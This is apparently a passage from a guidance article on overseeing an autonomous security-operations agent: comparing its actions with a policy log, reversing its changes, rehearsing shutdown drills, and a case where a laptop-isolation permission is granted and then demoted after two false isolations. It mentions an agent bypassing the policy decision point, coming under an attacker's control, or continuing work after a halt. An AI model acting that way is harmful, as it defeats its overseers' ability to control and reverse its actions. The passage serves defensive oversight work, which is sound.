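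### How to find and reverse what it did

The policy decision point's log lists every action it allowed. Staff should compare this log with the records of the firewall manager, the user directory and the endpoint software. A change that appears in those records but not in the log suggests that the agent bypassed the policy decision point, or that someone else used the agent's credentials.

They should then restore the access the repair team needs, followed by the systems the business depends on most. They should not reverse everything at once, because some of the isolated laptops may really be infected.

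Vallabhaneni and colleagues require their agent to write a script that reverses each action it proposes. An agent under an attacker's control could write a harmful script, so the company should use separate software to record the existing setting before each change.

Some of the agent's actions can't simply be reversed. Staff have to change any passwords it read and re-examine any alerts it closed. Re-examining three days of closed alerts, about 330, would take 16 or 17 hours at three minutes each.

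### Why the halt needs rehearsal

A written procedure may depend on an employee who has left, or on a console that needs the user directory the agent has just damaged, so the company should rehearse it twice a year, including once at night, and after any major change to the gateway.

Before a shutdown drill, staff could queue a scan of a spare machine, a request to isolate a spare laptop and the renewal of a block on a test address. They would then halt the agent and check whether any of the three tasks still went ahead. They should record how long it took to reach someone who could stop the agent, how long the agent kept working after that, and how long it took to reverse a set of test changes.

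Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports the UK agency's view that an agent is not ready for deployment if its owner can't understand, monitor or contain it. By that standard, after a failed drill, every tier 2 action should go back to requiring human approval until the company has fixed the fault and repeated the drill.

### One permission, from trial to demotion

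In October, the company replays 60 past incidents. The agent twice requests isolation of the wrong laptop because two machines have similar names. The company changes the request to use inventory numbers, and the agent passes the second replay. It spends November and December in shadow mode.

From January to March, analysts approve each isolation. The agent makes 40 requests, each for a separate incident, and later investigation confirms that all were right. On 1 April, the chief operating officer lets it isolate up to five laptops per incident without approval until 30 June. The authorisation records that the error rate could still be as high as 7.5%.

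By early June, the agent has correctly isolated 36 laptops, including laptop 417. On 9 June, it isolates a laptop whose owner was using a legitimate remote-support program. The help desk releases the laptop after 20 minutes. On 17 June, the same thing happens to another employee. An analyst records the second false isolation, and the policy decision point immediately moves laptop isolation back to tier 3. The agent can still end sessions and block single connections.

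The agent's model hasn't changed since the trial, but the vendor updated the endpoint software on 1 June, and a new detection rule now rates the support program as high-confidence password theft. The 40 clean cases came from the old rules, so they didn't reveal this problem. Because both errors have the same cause, they are weak evidence that the agent has become less accurate in general.

The demotion was still right, because the new rule would have kept isolating laptops. But the company shouldn't leave the permission in tier 3 for long. Waiting for approval during one real attack could do far more damage than the two mistakes did. Staff replay recent alerts through the updated software and find no other rule with the same fault. The chief operating officer can then sign a new authorisation that runs from 1 July to 30 September and excludes alerts from the faulty rule.
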